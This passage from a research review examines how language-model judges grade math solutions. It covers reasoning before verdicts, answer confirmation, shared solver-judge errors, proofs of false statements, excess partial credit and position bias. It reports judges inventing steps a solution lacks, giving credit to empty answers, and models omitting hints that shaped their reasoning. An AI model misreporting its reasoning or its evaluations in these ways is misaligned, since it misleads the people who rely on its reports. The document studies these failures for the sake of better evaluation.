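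For Qwen3-4B, judging with reasoning took between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens as judging without it, depending on the data. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, called a router, to decide which comparisons need reasoning. On data like its training data, the router matched or exceeded the accuracy of reasoning on every comparison, with about half as many tokens. A router makes most sense for a mixed workload, because it can safely skip reasoning less often when every comparison is about mathematics.

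The evidence favors having math judges reason before they give a final verdict. It is strongest for small models, since the accuracy tests above included no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Evidence before a preference

A judge rationalizes when it writes reasons to fit a verdict that something else produced. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested for this by showing judges labels that should not have affected their verdicts. The judges compared two summaries of a document, so the results apply to mathematics only by analogy.

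In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Neither was clearly better: two people who compared 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each compared 1,000 pairs under five conditions:

- no labels;
- labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional summarization program;
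- the same labels swapped;
- a credible-looking badge that carries no information;
- swapped labels, followed by the original ones after the judge had given its verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three procedures. The first was a direct prompt to say which summary was better and why. The second added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, **Proof-Before-Preference**, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them. It could not give a verdict at this stage or change the notes later. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only the notes, and combined the scores into a verdict with a one-sentence justification.

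The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict after the labels were corrected, and how often it called a tie under Proof-Before-Preference when there were no labels. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Changed, direct prompt | Changed, named criteria | Changed, Proof-Before-Preference | Ties, Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 | 92.4 |
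| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 | 88.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 | 89.7 |

The difference is large, but the tie rates in the last column explain much of it. A judge that declares a tie on 92 percent of pairs has few verdicts to change. Even if its verdicts before and after the correction were unrelated, only about 15 percent would differ.

A more convincing result is that, with Proof-Before-Preference, Gemma still called most pairs ties when labels were shown. With named criteria, it called 840 of 1,000 pairs ties without labels, but only 215 with the original labels. With Proof-Before-Preference, those numbers were 937 and 925. Since nearly all the pairs really were ties, the procedure largely kept irrelevant labels from affecting Gemma's judgments.

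Doing well on these pairs doesn't show that the procedure makes a judge better at finding real differences. A judge that called almost everything a tie would also do well on them, but it would be useless for choosing between an answer of 42 and one of 126. A fair test also needs pairs in which one solution is better and the label favors the other.

Some of the other results are hard to interpret. With the direct prompt, Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs under both the original and the swapped labels. A judge that followed the labels should have switched to summary 2 after the swap. Tapwal and colleagues also didn't have the judge answer again with the same labels, so some verdicts may have changed because the judge was asked twice. They report no confidence intervals.

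The experiment also changes several things at once. Proof-Before-Preference adds quotations, separate stages and numerical scores, and any of these could account for the result. The output order differs too, because the published versions of the direct prompt and the prompt with named criteria put the verdict before the explanation. The prompt with named criteria therefore produced no written evidence before the verdict, and it did about as badly as the direct one. That fits the idea that evidence has to come first, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of order from the effects of the other changes.

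Feng and colleagues tried a related precaution: they had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This lowered inconsistency by 16.1 percent. A judge that picks its criteria while looking at two answers can pick ones that favor the answer it already prefers, and a fixed rubric makes this harder. In a math prompt, a clear standard such as answer correctness partly serves the same purpose.

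Proof-Before-Preference could be adapted to mathematics with two calls. In the first, the judge would recompute each step and record the results without labeling anything. In the second, it would see the problem and these notes, but not the solutions, and would label both answers. This would keep a solution's length and confident tone out of the second call, but the judge would then depend entirely on the notes. If it never counted the sides of the hexagon in the first call, it would be less likely to notice the error in the second, because the notes would contain only correct arithmetic.

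When the irrelevant influence is a label, a simpler remedy is to remove it. Judging a math solution doesn't require the name of the model that wrote it or the number of other candidates that gave the same answer.

### Neutral checks at each step

Liu and colleagues don't report a version of PairJudge RM without the neutral-check rule. The model's training data had to follow the template, which includes this rule. All the results therefore include any effect the rule has, but they don't isolate it.

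The other studies in this section don't measure it either. Feng and colleagues removed the whole explanation. Jayarao and colleagues switched a reasoning mode on and off, as did Zhang and colleagues. Tapwal and colleagues changed an entire procedure for judging summaries.

The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues' GenPRM, which wrote an analysis and ran code before labeling each step. It did much better than a model trained to give only the labels. A judge that labels a step before checking it has the same disadvantage as the labels-only model, because nothing it then writes about the step can affect the label. This is an indirect reason to expect that asking for checks before conclusions will help.

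But the effect is probably smaller than that gap. A judge that labels a step too early still writes its reasons before moving to the next step, and it gives its final labels after all of its reasons, so it can correct itself along the way. For instance, it might reject 6 × 7 = 42, recompute the product, get 42, and withdraw the objection. An early verdict does lasting harm only if the judge keeps defending it or carries it into the final label.

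PairJudge's rule also combines two instructions, one about order and one about neutrality, and a check can satisfy the first without the second. For example, a check that begins with "Does this step confuse area with perimeter?" comes before any conclusion but already focuses on one particular fault. That focus need not be a flaw, since Guo and colleagues' judges did better when the prompt listed typical errors, and a specific suspicion may lead to a real mistake that a neutral reading would miss. The argument for putting the evidence first is therefore stronger than the argument for a neutral tone.

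A program can enforce a ban on a phrase by flagging any check whose first sentence contains "correct" or "incorrect". It would miss a check that opens with "There is a problem here", which commits the judge just as much. A fixed format works better, with a field for the evidence followed by a field for the label.

### Verdicts formed before the writing starts

The rule controls only what the judge writes. Before it writes its first word, the judge has processed the problem and both solutions, and that computation may already favor a verdict. If so, the judge can follow the rule and still select evidence that supports that verdict. It might recompute a multiplication that it predicts is right and skip a doubtful inference, or accept a faulty step because the final answer matches the one it predicted.

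Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier research that makes this a serious possibility. Turpin and colleagues found that models used hidden hints to reach their answers but left the hints out of their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues later found that reasoning models also often failed to mention hints that had clearly influenced them.

But reasoning sometimes changes the verdict instead of justifying one that was already fixed. Jayarao and colleagues compared judging with and without thinking, item by item, on the reasoning category. In about 17 percent of cases, the judge was right only with thinking, and in about 2 percent only without it. In 80 percent, it was right both ways, so it may not have needed the extra reasoning.

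Even when reasoning improves a verdict, the written explanation may not accurately describe how the judge reached it. Tapwal and colleagues tried to measure this in cases where a misleading label left the verdict unchanged. They compared the explanation's wording with descriptions of the two labels to test whether it had moved toward the misleading one. The highest score for any judge was about 0.43, on a scale where 0.5 means no lean either way. By this measure, the explanations didn't lean toward the misleading labels overall, so the result isn't good evidence of rationalization.

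How much this matters depends on how the judge is used. For choosing among candidate solutions, only the accuracy of the verdict matters. If a student or a model will learn from the checks, the reasons must be right too. Written reasons are much easier to verify in mathematics than in a task like judging which summary is more fluent. A reader can confirm the count of 18 triangle sides, 6 of them on the edge, without knowing whether it influenced the judge.

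Reasoning models may reach a verdict in their private reasoning before they write the first visible check. Putting the checks before the conclusion would then change only how the reply is presented.

Two of the judges that Feng and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, work this way. Across all subjects, removing the visible explanation hardly changed their inconsistency on hard pairs, which went from 25.0 to 24.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 39.6 to 41.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1. On easy pairs, both became slightly less consistent. These results are roughly what we would expect if most of the judging happens before the visible reply, but consistency is too indirect a measure to settle whether it does.

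If a model reasons privately before it answers, the neutral-check rule would have to influence that reasoning to change the verdict. A prompt can ask the model to apply the rule there, but users often can't see the private reasoning to check whether it complied. The rule can still make the visible checks easier to follow, since readers see the evidence before the conclusion.

### How to test the rule

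A direct test would give one judge the same solutions with several prompts that differ only in how each step check is written:

| Prompt | Form of each step check | What the comparison with the first prompt shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral evidence, then the label | – |
| 2 | The label, then the evidence | The effect of order |
| 3 | Evidence that starts from a suspected fault, then the label | The effect of neutral wording |
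| 4 | The label alone | The effect of writing evidence at all |

All four prompts should ask for the final labels at the end, and the first three should have the same token limit so that none does better just because it allows longer checks. The solutions need expert labels for their steps, like those in ProcessBench, and the test should include many correct steps. An early "incorrect" can lead the judge to invent a fault in a correct step, and an early "correct" can lead it to miss an error. The results should report these false rejections and missed errors separately, along with the accuracy of the final labels.

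The experiment needs enough steps to detect a modest effect. Suppose the experimenter takes one step from each of 1,000 solutions, and the evidence-first and verdict-first prompts give different labels on 100 of them, with exactly one prompt right each time. If the evidence-first prompt is right on 65 of those and the verdict-first prompt on 35, the evidence-first prompt is 3 percentage points more accurate overall. Two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 200 tries.

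A second experiment could measure how strongly an early verdict affects the judge's final one. Many open models let the user write the first words of the reply. The experimenter could begin the check of a correct step with "This step is incorrect because" and the check of a wrong step with "This step is correct because", then count how often the judge still reaches the right verdict. If it nearly always does, the ban on such openings matters little.

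Both experiments should run with private reasoning on and off to show whether the rule still has an effect on models that reason first. PairJudge RM would need a different test because it was trained on one order. The experimenter would train two copies on the same judgments, one with the evidence first and one with the labels moved to the front of each check, and compare how well they select solutions.

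## Wrong mathematics that judges accept

A judge can check every step before giving a verdict and still pass a solution that an expert would fail. The solution may reach the right answer through invalid steps, or contain a mistake that the judge would make too. It may also "prove" a false statement, or get marks for work it doesn't contain. The studies below all had judges grade one solution at a time, so for each failure we also have to ask whether seeing a second solution would help the judge catch it.

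### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Solvers often reach right answers to competition problems through bad reasoning. Guo and colleagues tested two solvers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reached the right answer on 117 of 146 problems. Experts found valid reasoning behind only 58 of those answers, or 49.6 percent. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, 13 answers were right, but none had valid reasoning. Both solvers date from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

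According to the paper's text, 57.7 percent of the solutions sampled from OpenMathReasoning, a data set for training models, contain flaws. In its table, however, 57.7 percent is the share of right answers with valid reasoning. Only the table's version fits the totals, so 42.3 percent of the right answers have flawed reasoning.

Sun and colleagues tested whether judges notice such solutions. They took problems with correct worked solutions, mostly at grade-school and competition level, and damaged them in ways that left the final answer unchanged. The result was 1,001 items of four kinds:

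- Circular reasoning: the solution asserts the answer in academic language without deriving it.
- Missing premises: the problem lacks a fact it needs, and the solution uses that fact anyway.
- Missing reasoning: the solution lacks a necessary step.
- Shuffled reasoning: the steps appear in random order.

The judges graded each solution from 0 to 3, and a 3 counted as a pass. All nine models could solve nearly all of the original problems. They passed at least 90.5 percent of the undamaged solutions and rejected at least 97.4 percent of solutions with wrong answers. But o1 rejected only 25.2 percent of the damaged solutions with right answers, GPT-5 51.6 percent, DeepSeek-R1 53.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9 percent. Claude Fable 5 did best with 83.4 percent, ahead of GPT 6 Astra.

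The four kinds of damage aren't equally serious. Most judges caught circular reasoning, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. In one shuffled item, Jake watches a 52-hour show for half a day on Monday, 4 hours on Tuesday, a quarter of a day on Wednesday, and half of the total so far on Thursday. The task is to find how many hours remain for Friday. The solution contains every line of a valid argument (12 + 4 + 6 = 22, 22 ÷ 2 = 11, 22 + 11 = 33, 52 − 33 = 19) but in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 worked out each value, found that they all matched, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks.

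The prompt included an example of a shuffled solution that earned only 1 point, so GPT-5.4 didn't follow its instructions. But nothing in the solution is false, and its lines form a complete argument once reordered. The prompt had no example of a missing step, the kind of damage that judges most often overlooked.

People also had trouble with missing steps. When Sun and colleagues had 195 adults grade a grade-school subset with the same rubric, the adults' accuracy on missing steps was close to chance. Overall, the adults rejected 74.5 percent of the damaged solutions, a smaller share than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 rejected on the full set, which includes harder problems. Sun and colleagues stress that people's accuracy in grading these solutions was only 6.3 percentage points below their accuracy in solving problems, a much smaller gap than the models had. The gap is small partly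 because people solved only 80.8 percent of the problems.

#### How answer confirmation works

Sun and colleagues attribute this to answer confirmation. The judge solves the problem, sees that its answer matches the solution's, and then reads the steps with its conclusion already settled. One sign of this in the judges' written reasoning is that the judge starts from the final answer, as GPT-5.4 did with Jake's show.

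A judge may also supply reasoning that the solution lacks. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to the toy-vehicle solution that appeals to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". It credited the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, although the solution only checks that 20 fits. In another item, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates 60 − 20 = 40, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without showing how. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the 15 was missing and decided that the student must have subtracted it "internally".

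Sun and colleagues tested whether the answer influences the verdict by adding 1 to the final answer of flawed solutions that four open models had passed. The verdict flipped in 50.5 to 87.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. They then left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activations for the answer with those for the wrong answer. This flipped 52.2 to 85.6 percent of verdicts.

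The final answer clearly affects these judges' decisions, but the test doesn't show that they ignore the steps. Raising the answer by 1 also makes it disagree with the steps, since the last step may give 19 while the solution states 20. A judge that only checked whether each step follows from the one before should reject that solution too.

Another of their experiments examined whether a judge's verdict is fixed before it starts writing. They trained simple classifiers to estimate, from GPT-oss-20B's internal state, whether the model was treating a solution as valid. For flawed solutions that the model went on to pass, the estimate began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. In these cases, the model's own reasoning seems to have led it to accept the solution. The classifiers were trained only on cases where the model's verdict was right, so they may track the coming verdict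 rather than the model's assessment of validity, but either way the verdict formed during the reasoning.

#### What reduces it

A warning in the prompt isn't enough. Sun and colleagues also gave the four open models a short prompt saying that any gap makes a solution incorrect, even if the answer is right, but all four still did much worse on the damaged solutions. Checking each step in a separate call, with a list of typical errors, raised the scores of every judge that Guo and colleagues tested.

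Results from process reward models suggest that hiding the final answer would not solve the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores each step from the text up to that point, so a final answer on the last line can't influence the earlier scores. It still rejected only 67.8 percent of the damaged solutions. It caught 91 percent of the circular ones and 49 percent of those with a missing step, where every remaining statement may be true. Sun and colleagues suspect that such models give too little weight to what came before a step, and that training labels derived from final answers add to the problem.

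A stricter output format could help catch reasoning that the judge invents. The prompt can require the judge to copy the line of the solution that justifies each step, and a program can check that the line appears in the solution. GPT 6 Astra could not have quoted t + 2t = 60 from the toy-vehicle solution, which doesn't contain that equation. Sun and colleagues didn't test this format.

#### Does it carry over to pairs?

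Answer confirmation does no harm if the judge is assessing answer correctness and its own answer is right. PairJudge RM's tournament pairs solutions with different answers, so a judge that solves the problem correctly can choose the right solution by picking the one that agrees with its answer.

Judges have trouble comparing the reasoning in two solutions that reach the same correct answer. Seeing a sound derivation next to a circular one might make the gap obvious. It might also supply the missing steps, which the judge could then read into the weaker solution. An experiment could settle which effect occurs by pairing each damaged solution with its original.

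### Errors that solver and judge share

Answer confirmation becomes more harmful when the judge's own answer is wrong. In the problem about cable and streaming prices, the candidate solution missed the word "each" and got $42 instead of $34. A judge that overlooks the same word will also get $42 and report that an independent calculation confirms the answer.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how the relationship between solver and judge affects such mistakes. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. The judge saw a problem and one solution, reasoned about it, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The solution came from the judge itself, another model in its family, or a model from a different family.

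Their main measure is verifier gain:

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The gain is therefore the improvement in accuracy we would get by sampling solutions until the judge accepts one, with no limit on the number of samples. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right. A judge that accepts 54 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones has a precision of 54/64, or 84 percent, and a gain of 24 points. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the solver might accept 54 correct solutions and 36 wrong ones. Its precision is 54/90, or 60 percent, and its gain is zero.

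High accuracy can hide a judge's tendency to accept wrong solutions. If a solver is right 95 times out of 100, a judge that accepts everything is 95 percent accurate but catches none of the wrong solutions.

Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models judged their own solutions, and better solvers gained no more from judging themselves than weaker ones did. Better solvers also accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong solutions, and the gain was smaller, when the solver's texts were more similar to their own.

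Shared mistakes are one explanation. Another is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of solutions from Qwen3 and 73 percent from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 percent from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate check of a Qwen3 or DeepSeek solution therefore mostly repeats what the solver already did.

Some of the apparent bias toward a model's own work may also come from differences in the solutions being judged. Lu and colleagues average over whatever solutions each judge receives, and a strong model judging itself receives mostly correct ones. If it solves 95 percent of the problems, its gain can't exceed 5 points. When it judges weaker solvers from other families, its gain can be larger. A strong solver's few mistakes are also likely to be harder to spot. A cleaner test would give the same solutions to two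 equally strong judges, only one of which wrote them.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such bias in the grading of university-level proofs. Seven models judged proofs written by five models, and human experts scored the same proofs. After adjusting for the expert's score and each judge's general strictness, the study estimated how much extra credit a judge gave to proofs from its own model family. The effect ranged from −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was largest for Gemini 3 Pro, the only judge that graded its own proofs. These averages could still hide a larger effect confined to wrong proofs, where Lu and colleagues found one.

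#### Problems the judge can't solve

Lu and colleagues found that better solvers were generally more accurate judges, and that models judged more accurately on the tasks they solved more often. These results are averages over whole models and tasks, so they don't show how well a judge does on a particular problem that it gets wrong itself. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Krumdick and colleagues, who found that judges fail on problems beyond their own ability.

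A difference in task may explain why Srivatsa and colleagues found, in contrast, that solving a problem had little to do with finding the error in a solution to it. All the solutions in their study were wrong, and the models only had to locate the first mistake. When a judge must decide whether there is a mistake at all, its own wrong answer can lead it to accept a solution with the same error or reject a correct one.

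An easy precaution is to have the judge solve the problem several times before it sees any solution. If its answers vary, its verdicts on that problem deserve less weight. Even if the answers agree, the judge may have misread the problem every time, so it helps to add a judge from another model family. The second judge should be about as strong as the first, because a much weaker one will miss errors for other reasons.

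Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in questions that depend on factual knowledge. A filled-in Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

A pairwise judge has an advantage if only one solution contains the shared error. One solution to the streaming problem prices the bundle at 8 dollars and the other at 16, so even a judge that misread the problem has a reason to reread it. This may be why Singh and colleagues, and Guan and Du, saw clear gains from pairing when models judged their own work. When both solutions contain the error, the second does not help and may make the wrong answer look better supported.

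### False statements presented as true

Sometimes the problem itself asks for a proof of something false. A few of the 272 problems that Gonzalez and colleagues collected turned out to be like this, and their judges handled them badly.

In one algebra problem, a solver tried to prove a false statement by claiming that K[x, y], the polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain, which means that every ideal consists of the multiples of a single polynomial. The ideal of polynomials with no constant term is a counterexample. It contains x and y, so a polynomial that generated it would have to divide both, and only nonzero constants do. But the multiples of a nonzero constant include every polynomial. The human expert gave this proof a 0 and noted that the statement was wrong. Nearly all the judges gave 0.9 out of 1 to proofs of this statement, and GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument "mathematically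 sound and well-structured".

The instructions probably contributed, because they limited the judges to grading by the rubric, and a rubric for a proof describes what a complete proof contains. The prompt included nothing about checking whether the statement was true.

Another problem asked for a proof that a network has a unique minimum spanning tree (the lowest-weight set of edges that connects all its points) if and only if it has two properties. One direction is false, and some solvers gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 judged the counterexample valid but gave the solution 0.75 because the task was to prove the equivalence. Gemini 3 Pro also took marks off for rejecting the statement, and gave 0.9.

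Gonzalez and colleagues present this as a case of judges punishing correct mathematics, but their own records show that DeepSeek-V3, which deducted marks for something the solver got right, also missed a real error. GPT-5 Pro recognized that the statement was false, but then claimed that one of the two properties is by itself equivalent to uniqueness. The human expert called that claim false as well and gave GPT-5 Pro only 0.25. DeepSeek-V3 described the claim as correct.

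The expert scores aren't always consistent either. On a problem about an impossible geometric construction, one expert gave 0.75 to a solution described as wrong in the accompanying comment. These are all individual cases, and the paper doesn't report how often judges accept proofs of false statements.

Judges will often see proofs of false statements if a problem is faulty, because solvers readily write them. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, altered 501 competition problems from 2025 so that each asked for a proof of something false. One, for example, asks for a proof that a nonzero function satisfies a certain equation, when none does. GPT-5 accepted the false statement 28.5 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the eleven models tested, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.1 percent of the time. Limited ability was part of the reason. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5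 accepted the false version of 20.8 percent of those whose original it could solve and 47.2 percent of the rest.

How the question is asked matters at least as much. Qwen3-4B accepted false statements 55.5 percent of the time, yet it could disprove the great majority of them when asked to. This suggests a remedy for judges, though Petrov and colleagues didn't test it on them. Before grading any proofs, one can ask the judge in a separate call to refute the statement, starting with small or extreme cases. If the judge finds a counterexample, someone should check it before grading begins.

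If both solutions claim to prove a false statement, the judge must be free to reject both. If one gives a counterexample instead, the contradiction between the solutions helps the judge find the error, and a counterexample is usually quick to check. But DeepSeek-V3 accepted a counterexample and still deducted marks. The prompt should therefore instruct the judge to count a valid refutation of a false statement as correct and a "proof" of it as incorrect.

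### Credit for work that earns none

When a judge grades with partial credit, it can also find an error and deduct too few points for it. *RealMath-Eval* tested this on 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and a rubric with marks for each step. For comparison, the same judges graded 224 answers to the same problems written by language models playing a student. The table shows how often, in percent, each judge matched the expert's score exactly and how often it was at least two points off.

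| Judge | Exact, students | Exact, models | Two or more points off, students | Two or more points off, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9 | 57.8 | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7 | 67.6 | 28.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 51.6 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 | 37.4 | 48.7 | 43.4 |

The rubric wasn't the problem. When a second person graded 50 of the students' answers, the two human scores matched exactly on 82 percent of them and never differed by two points or more.

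To find the causes of misgrading, the paper examined 64 answers that Gemini 3 Pro scored at least two points too high or too low. In 26, the model misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving credit for work that followed from a wrong calculation or was missing. In 20, it treated gaps in the logic more leniently than the human graders did. In the other 18, skipped steps or unusual formatting led it to misgrade the answer.

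Some of this is a matter of convention, such as whether correct work that builds on a wrong result earns a mark. The rubric sets the convention, but Gemini 3 Pro often applied a more generous rule instead.

Convention can't explain other cases. In *QEDBENCH*, some solvers failed, and their "solution" was just the problem statement followed by an error message. Human experts gave these a 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of them 0.25 and one 0.5, explaining that they contained no mathematical argument but did include the problem statement. It also gave 0.25 to a proof about a completely different problem because the proof was coherent.

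In these tests, the judges gave a score first and justified it in a second call. That order may have made their judgments worse, but Gonzalez and colleagues also looked at runs in which the judge could write an analysis before deciding. In those runs, the judges frequently described serious flaws and still gave a generous score, so writing the analysis first helps only if the judge bases its score on it.

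Excess credit matters most when it turns a fail into a pass. Gonzalez and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.9 as a pass. GPT-5.2 Pro, their best judge overall, passed 38.0 percent of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 percent. The experts failed about a third of all proofs. By these figures, roughly one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed should have failed. Not all of those are badly wrong, because a proof with one small, isolated mistake gets an expert score of 0.75, which is a fail.

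#### Why prompts help so little

*RealMath-Eval* tested several changes to the prompt with Gemini 3 Pro, which had graded 28.7 percent of answers at least two points off. That share rose to 34.8 percent with an extra verification phase, to 33.9 percent when the judge was asked to continue unclear reasoning in the student's own direction, and to 31.2 percent with voting among several judges. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus both remained below 40 percent exact agreement even when shown two graded answers to the same problem.

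Gonzalez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a stricter rubric that forbade advanced theorems the course wouldn't have covered. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the expert scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67. But the experts had graded by the original rubric, so a judge that followed the new one faithfully would have agreed with them less. A more informative test replaced the scale with pass or fail, and the most lenient judges still passed many proofs that the experts had failed.

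The difference between students' and models' answers is harder to explain. *RealMath-Eval* attributes it to the variety of human mistakes. In steps of flawed reasoning, a small language model gave the most likely word an average probability of 0.11 when a student had written the step and 0.33 when a model had. Rewriting 72 badly graded student answers in a standard style still left the grades for 88.9 percent of them at least two points off, so messy presentation isn't the main cause. But the students' answers were also transcribed from handwriting, which can introduce errors. The mix of scores matters as well, because an answer worth full marks or none is easier to grade exactly than one worth half.

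Best-of-N selection chooses among solutions written by models, so the figures for models' answers are more relevant. Comparing two solutions also removes some of the harm from generous grading, because a judge that overrates both by the same amount still ranks them correctly. If it overrates one more than the other, it can reverse the order, as when it gives an empty answer 0.5 and a real but badly flawed attempt 0.25.

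### Where judges do well

Petrov and colleagues needed a judge too, and theirs was accurate. It sorted responses to the altered problems into four groups:

- the response disproves the false statement and recovers the original one;
- it recovers the original without disproving the false one;
- it only notices that something is wrong;
- it tries to prove the false statement.

Petrov and colleagues labeled 240 responses by hand. The majority verdict of five calls to GPT-5-mini agreed with 95 percent of their labels.

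GPT-5-mini is much smaller than the judges that gave 0.9 to proofs of a false statement, but its task was easier. The prompt showed it the original problem next to the altered one, so it didn't have to discover that the statement was false. It also didn't have to check a proof, only recognize what the response attempted.

The same explanation fits the other results. The percentages in the table measure different things, so only the broad contrast between the rows is meaningful.

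| Study | What the judge had to decide | What it could rely on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | Does the response go along with a false statement? | The original problem, supplied | 95% agreement with people |
| Sun and colleagues, wrong answers | Is the solution flawless? | The right answer, which it could work out | At least 97.4% of flawed solutions rejected |
| Sun and colleagues, right answers | Is the solution flawless? | Only the steps | 25.2 to 83.4% of flawed solutions rejected |
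| *RealMath-Eval*, students | How many marks does the answer earn? | A reference solution and a rubric | 25.9 to 37.9% exact agreement |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Is the proof complete and correct? | A rubric, which didn't settle whether the statement was true | Best judge passed 38.0% of failing proofs |

Reference material helps when it resolves the question the judge has to answer. A known answer doesn't establish whether a derivation is valid, and it can make a bad derivation look better than it is. In *RealMath-Eval*, the judges had a full solution and a rubric, but they still had to decide how much credit an incomplete or unusual attempt deserved.

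Newer models accept fewer wrong solutions but still accept some. Of these studies, only Sun and colleagues' includes models as recent as GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and its best rejection rate is more than three times o1's. The judges in *RealMath-Eval* and *QEDBENCH* are older, so their failure rates may overstate the problem for a judge chosen today. Better problem-solving alone won't stop judges from accepting wrong solutions. GPT-5 could solve nearly all of Sun and colleagues' problems but still gave full marks to almost half of the damaged solutions.

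## How order, wording and length sway the verdict

A judge may reverse its verdict when the same two solutions swap places, or favor a solution because it is longer, tidier or more confidently worded. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the influence of such irrelevant factors bias. They distinguish it from error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to find a mistake. A stronger judge makes fewer errors but can still be biased.

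### Which position judges favor

Position bias arises only when a judge sees several solutions at once. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du measured how often their judges preferred the solution shown first. A judge without this bias would do so half the time.

| Solutions from | Judge | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.49 |
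| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |

GPT-5-mini tended to prefer the solution shown second when judging GPT-5.2's solutions, and the one shown first when judging Qwen3-8B's solutions on HMMT. Penalizing one position by a fixed amount would therefore help on some problem sets and hurt on others. The low rates of choosing the first solution may exaggerate the preference for the second, because the judges could also state no preference, and Guan and Du don't say whether those replies count in the total.

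The older GPT-4o-mini also favored different positions in different studies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it compared summaries and chose the same position in both orders 300 times, and in 273 of those cases it chose the second position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions.

Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when the rate is near 0.5, because the judge can favor whichever solution comes first on some pairs and whichever comes second on just as many others. The share of verdicts that change with the order is more informative. It would be 50 percent for a judge that guessed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports shares from 24 percent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 among four judges that had to name a winner.

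Feng and colleagues allowed ties, so a judge that chose at random among the three possible verdicts would be inconsistent two thirds of the time. On 1,120 pairs of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent 25.3 percent of the time and Llama 3 8B 76.2 percent. Llama 3 8B did worse than random guessing, which suggests it systematically favored one position.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. Judges are probably also prone to it when one solution to a math problem is right and the other is wrong, but both look equally convincing.

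### What judging both orders achieves

The usual remedy for order bias is to run the judge twice, once with the solutions in each order, and to accept a winner only if the judge picks the same solution both times. If the two verdicts differ, a program can pick a solution at random.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution. It picks the right solution in both orders for 74 pairs, in only one order for 18, and in neither for 8. If it judges each pair once, in a random order, it gets the 74 right and on average half of the 18, so its accuracy is 83 percent. Judging each pair in both orders and choosing at random when the verdicts disagree takes twice as many calls but gives the same average accuracy, because the random choice is also right for half of the 18 on average.

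Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage of a favored position. Suppose 15 of the 18 unstable pairs are judged correctly only when the right solution is first, and 3 only when it is second. A single call is then 89 percent accurate if the right solution is always first and 77 percent accurate if it is always second. The difference matters when a program always puts one model's solutions first. Choosing the order at random for each pair also prevents this problem, with half as many calls.

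The extra call is worth making because it identifies the 18 uncertain pairs. On the other 82, the judge is right 74 times, or 90 percent of the time, and the extra call doesn't reveal the 8 errors because the judge makes them in both orders. On the 18, its two verdicts together are no better than chance. A person, a stronger judge or a longer check can review just those pairs. If that settles 14 of the 18 correctly, overall accuracy rises to 88 percent.

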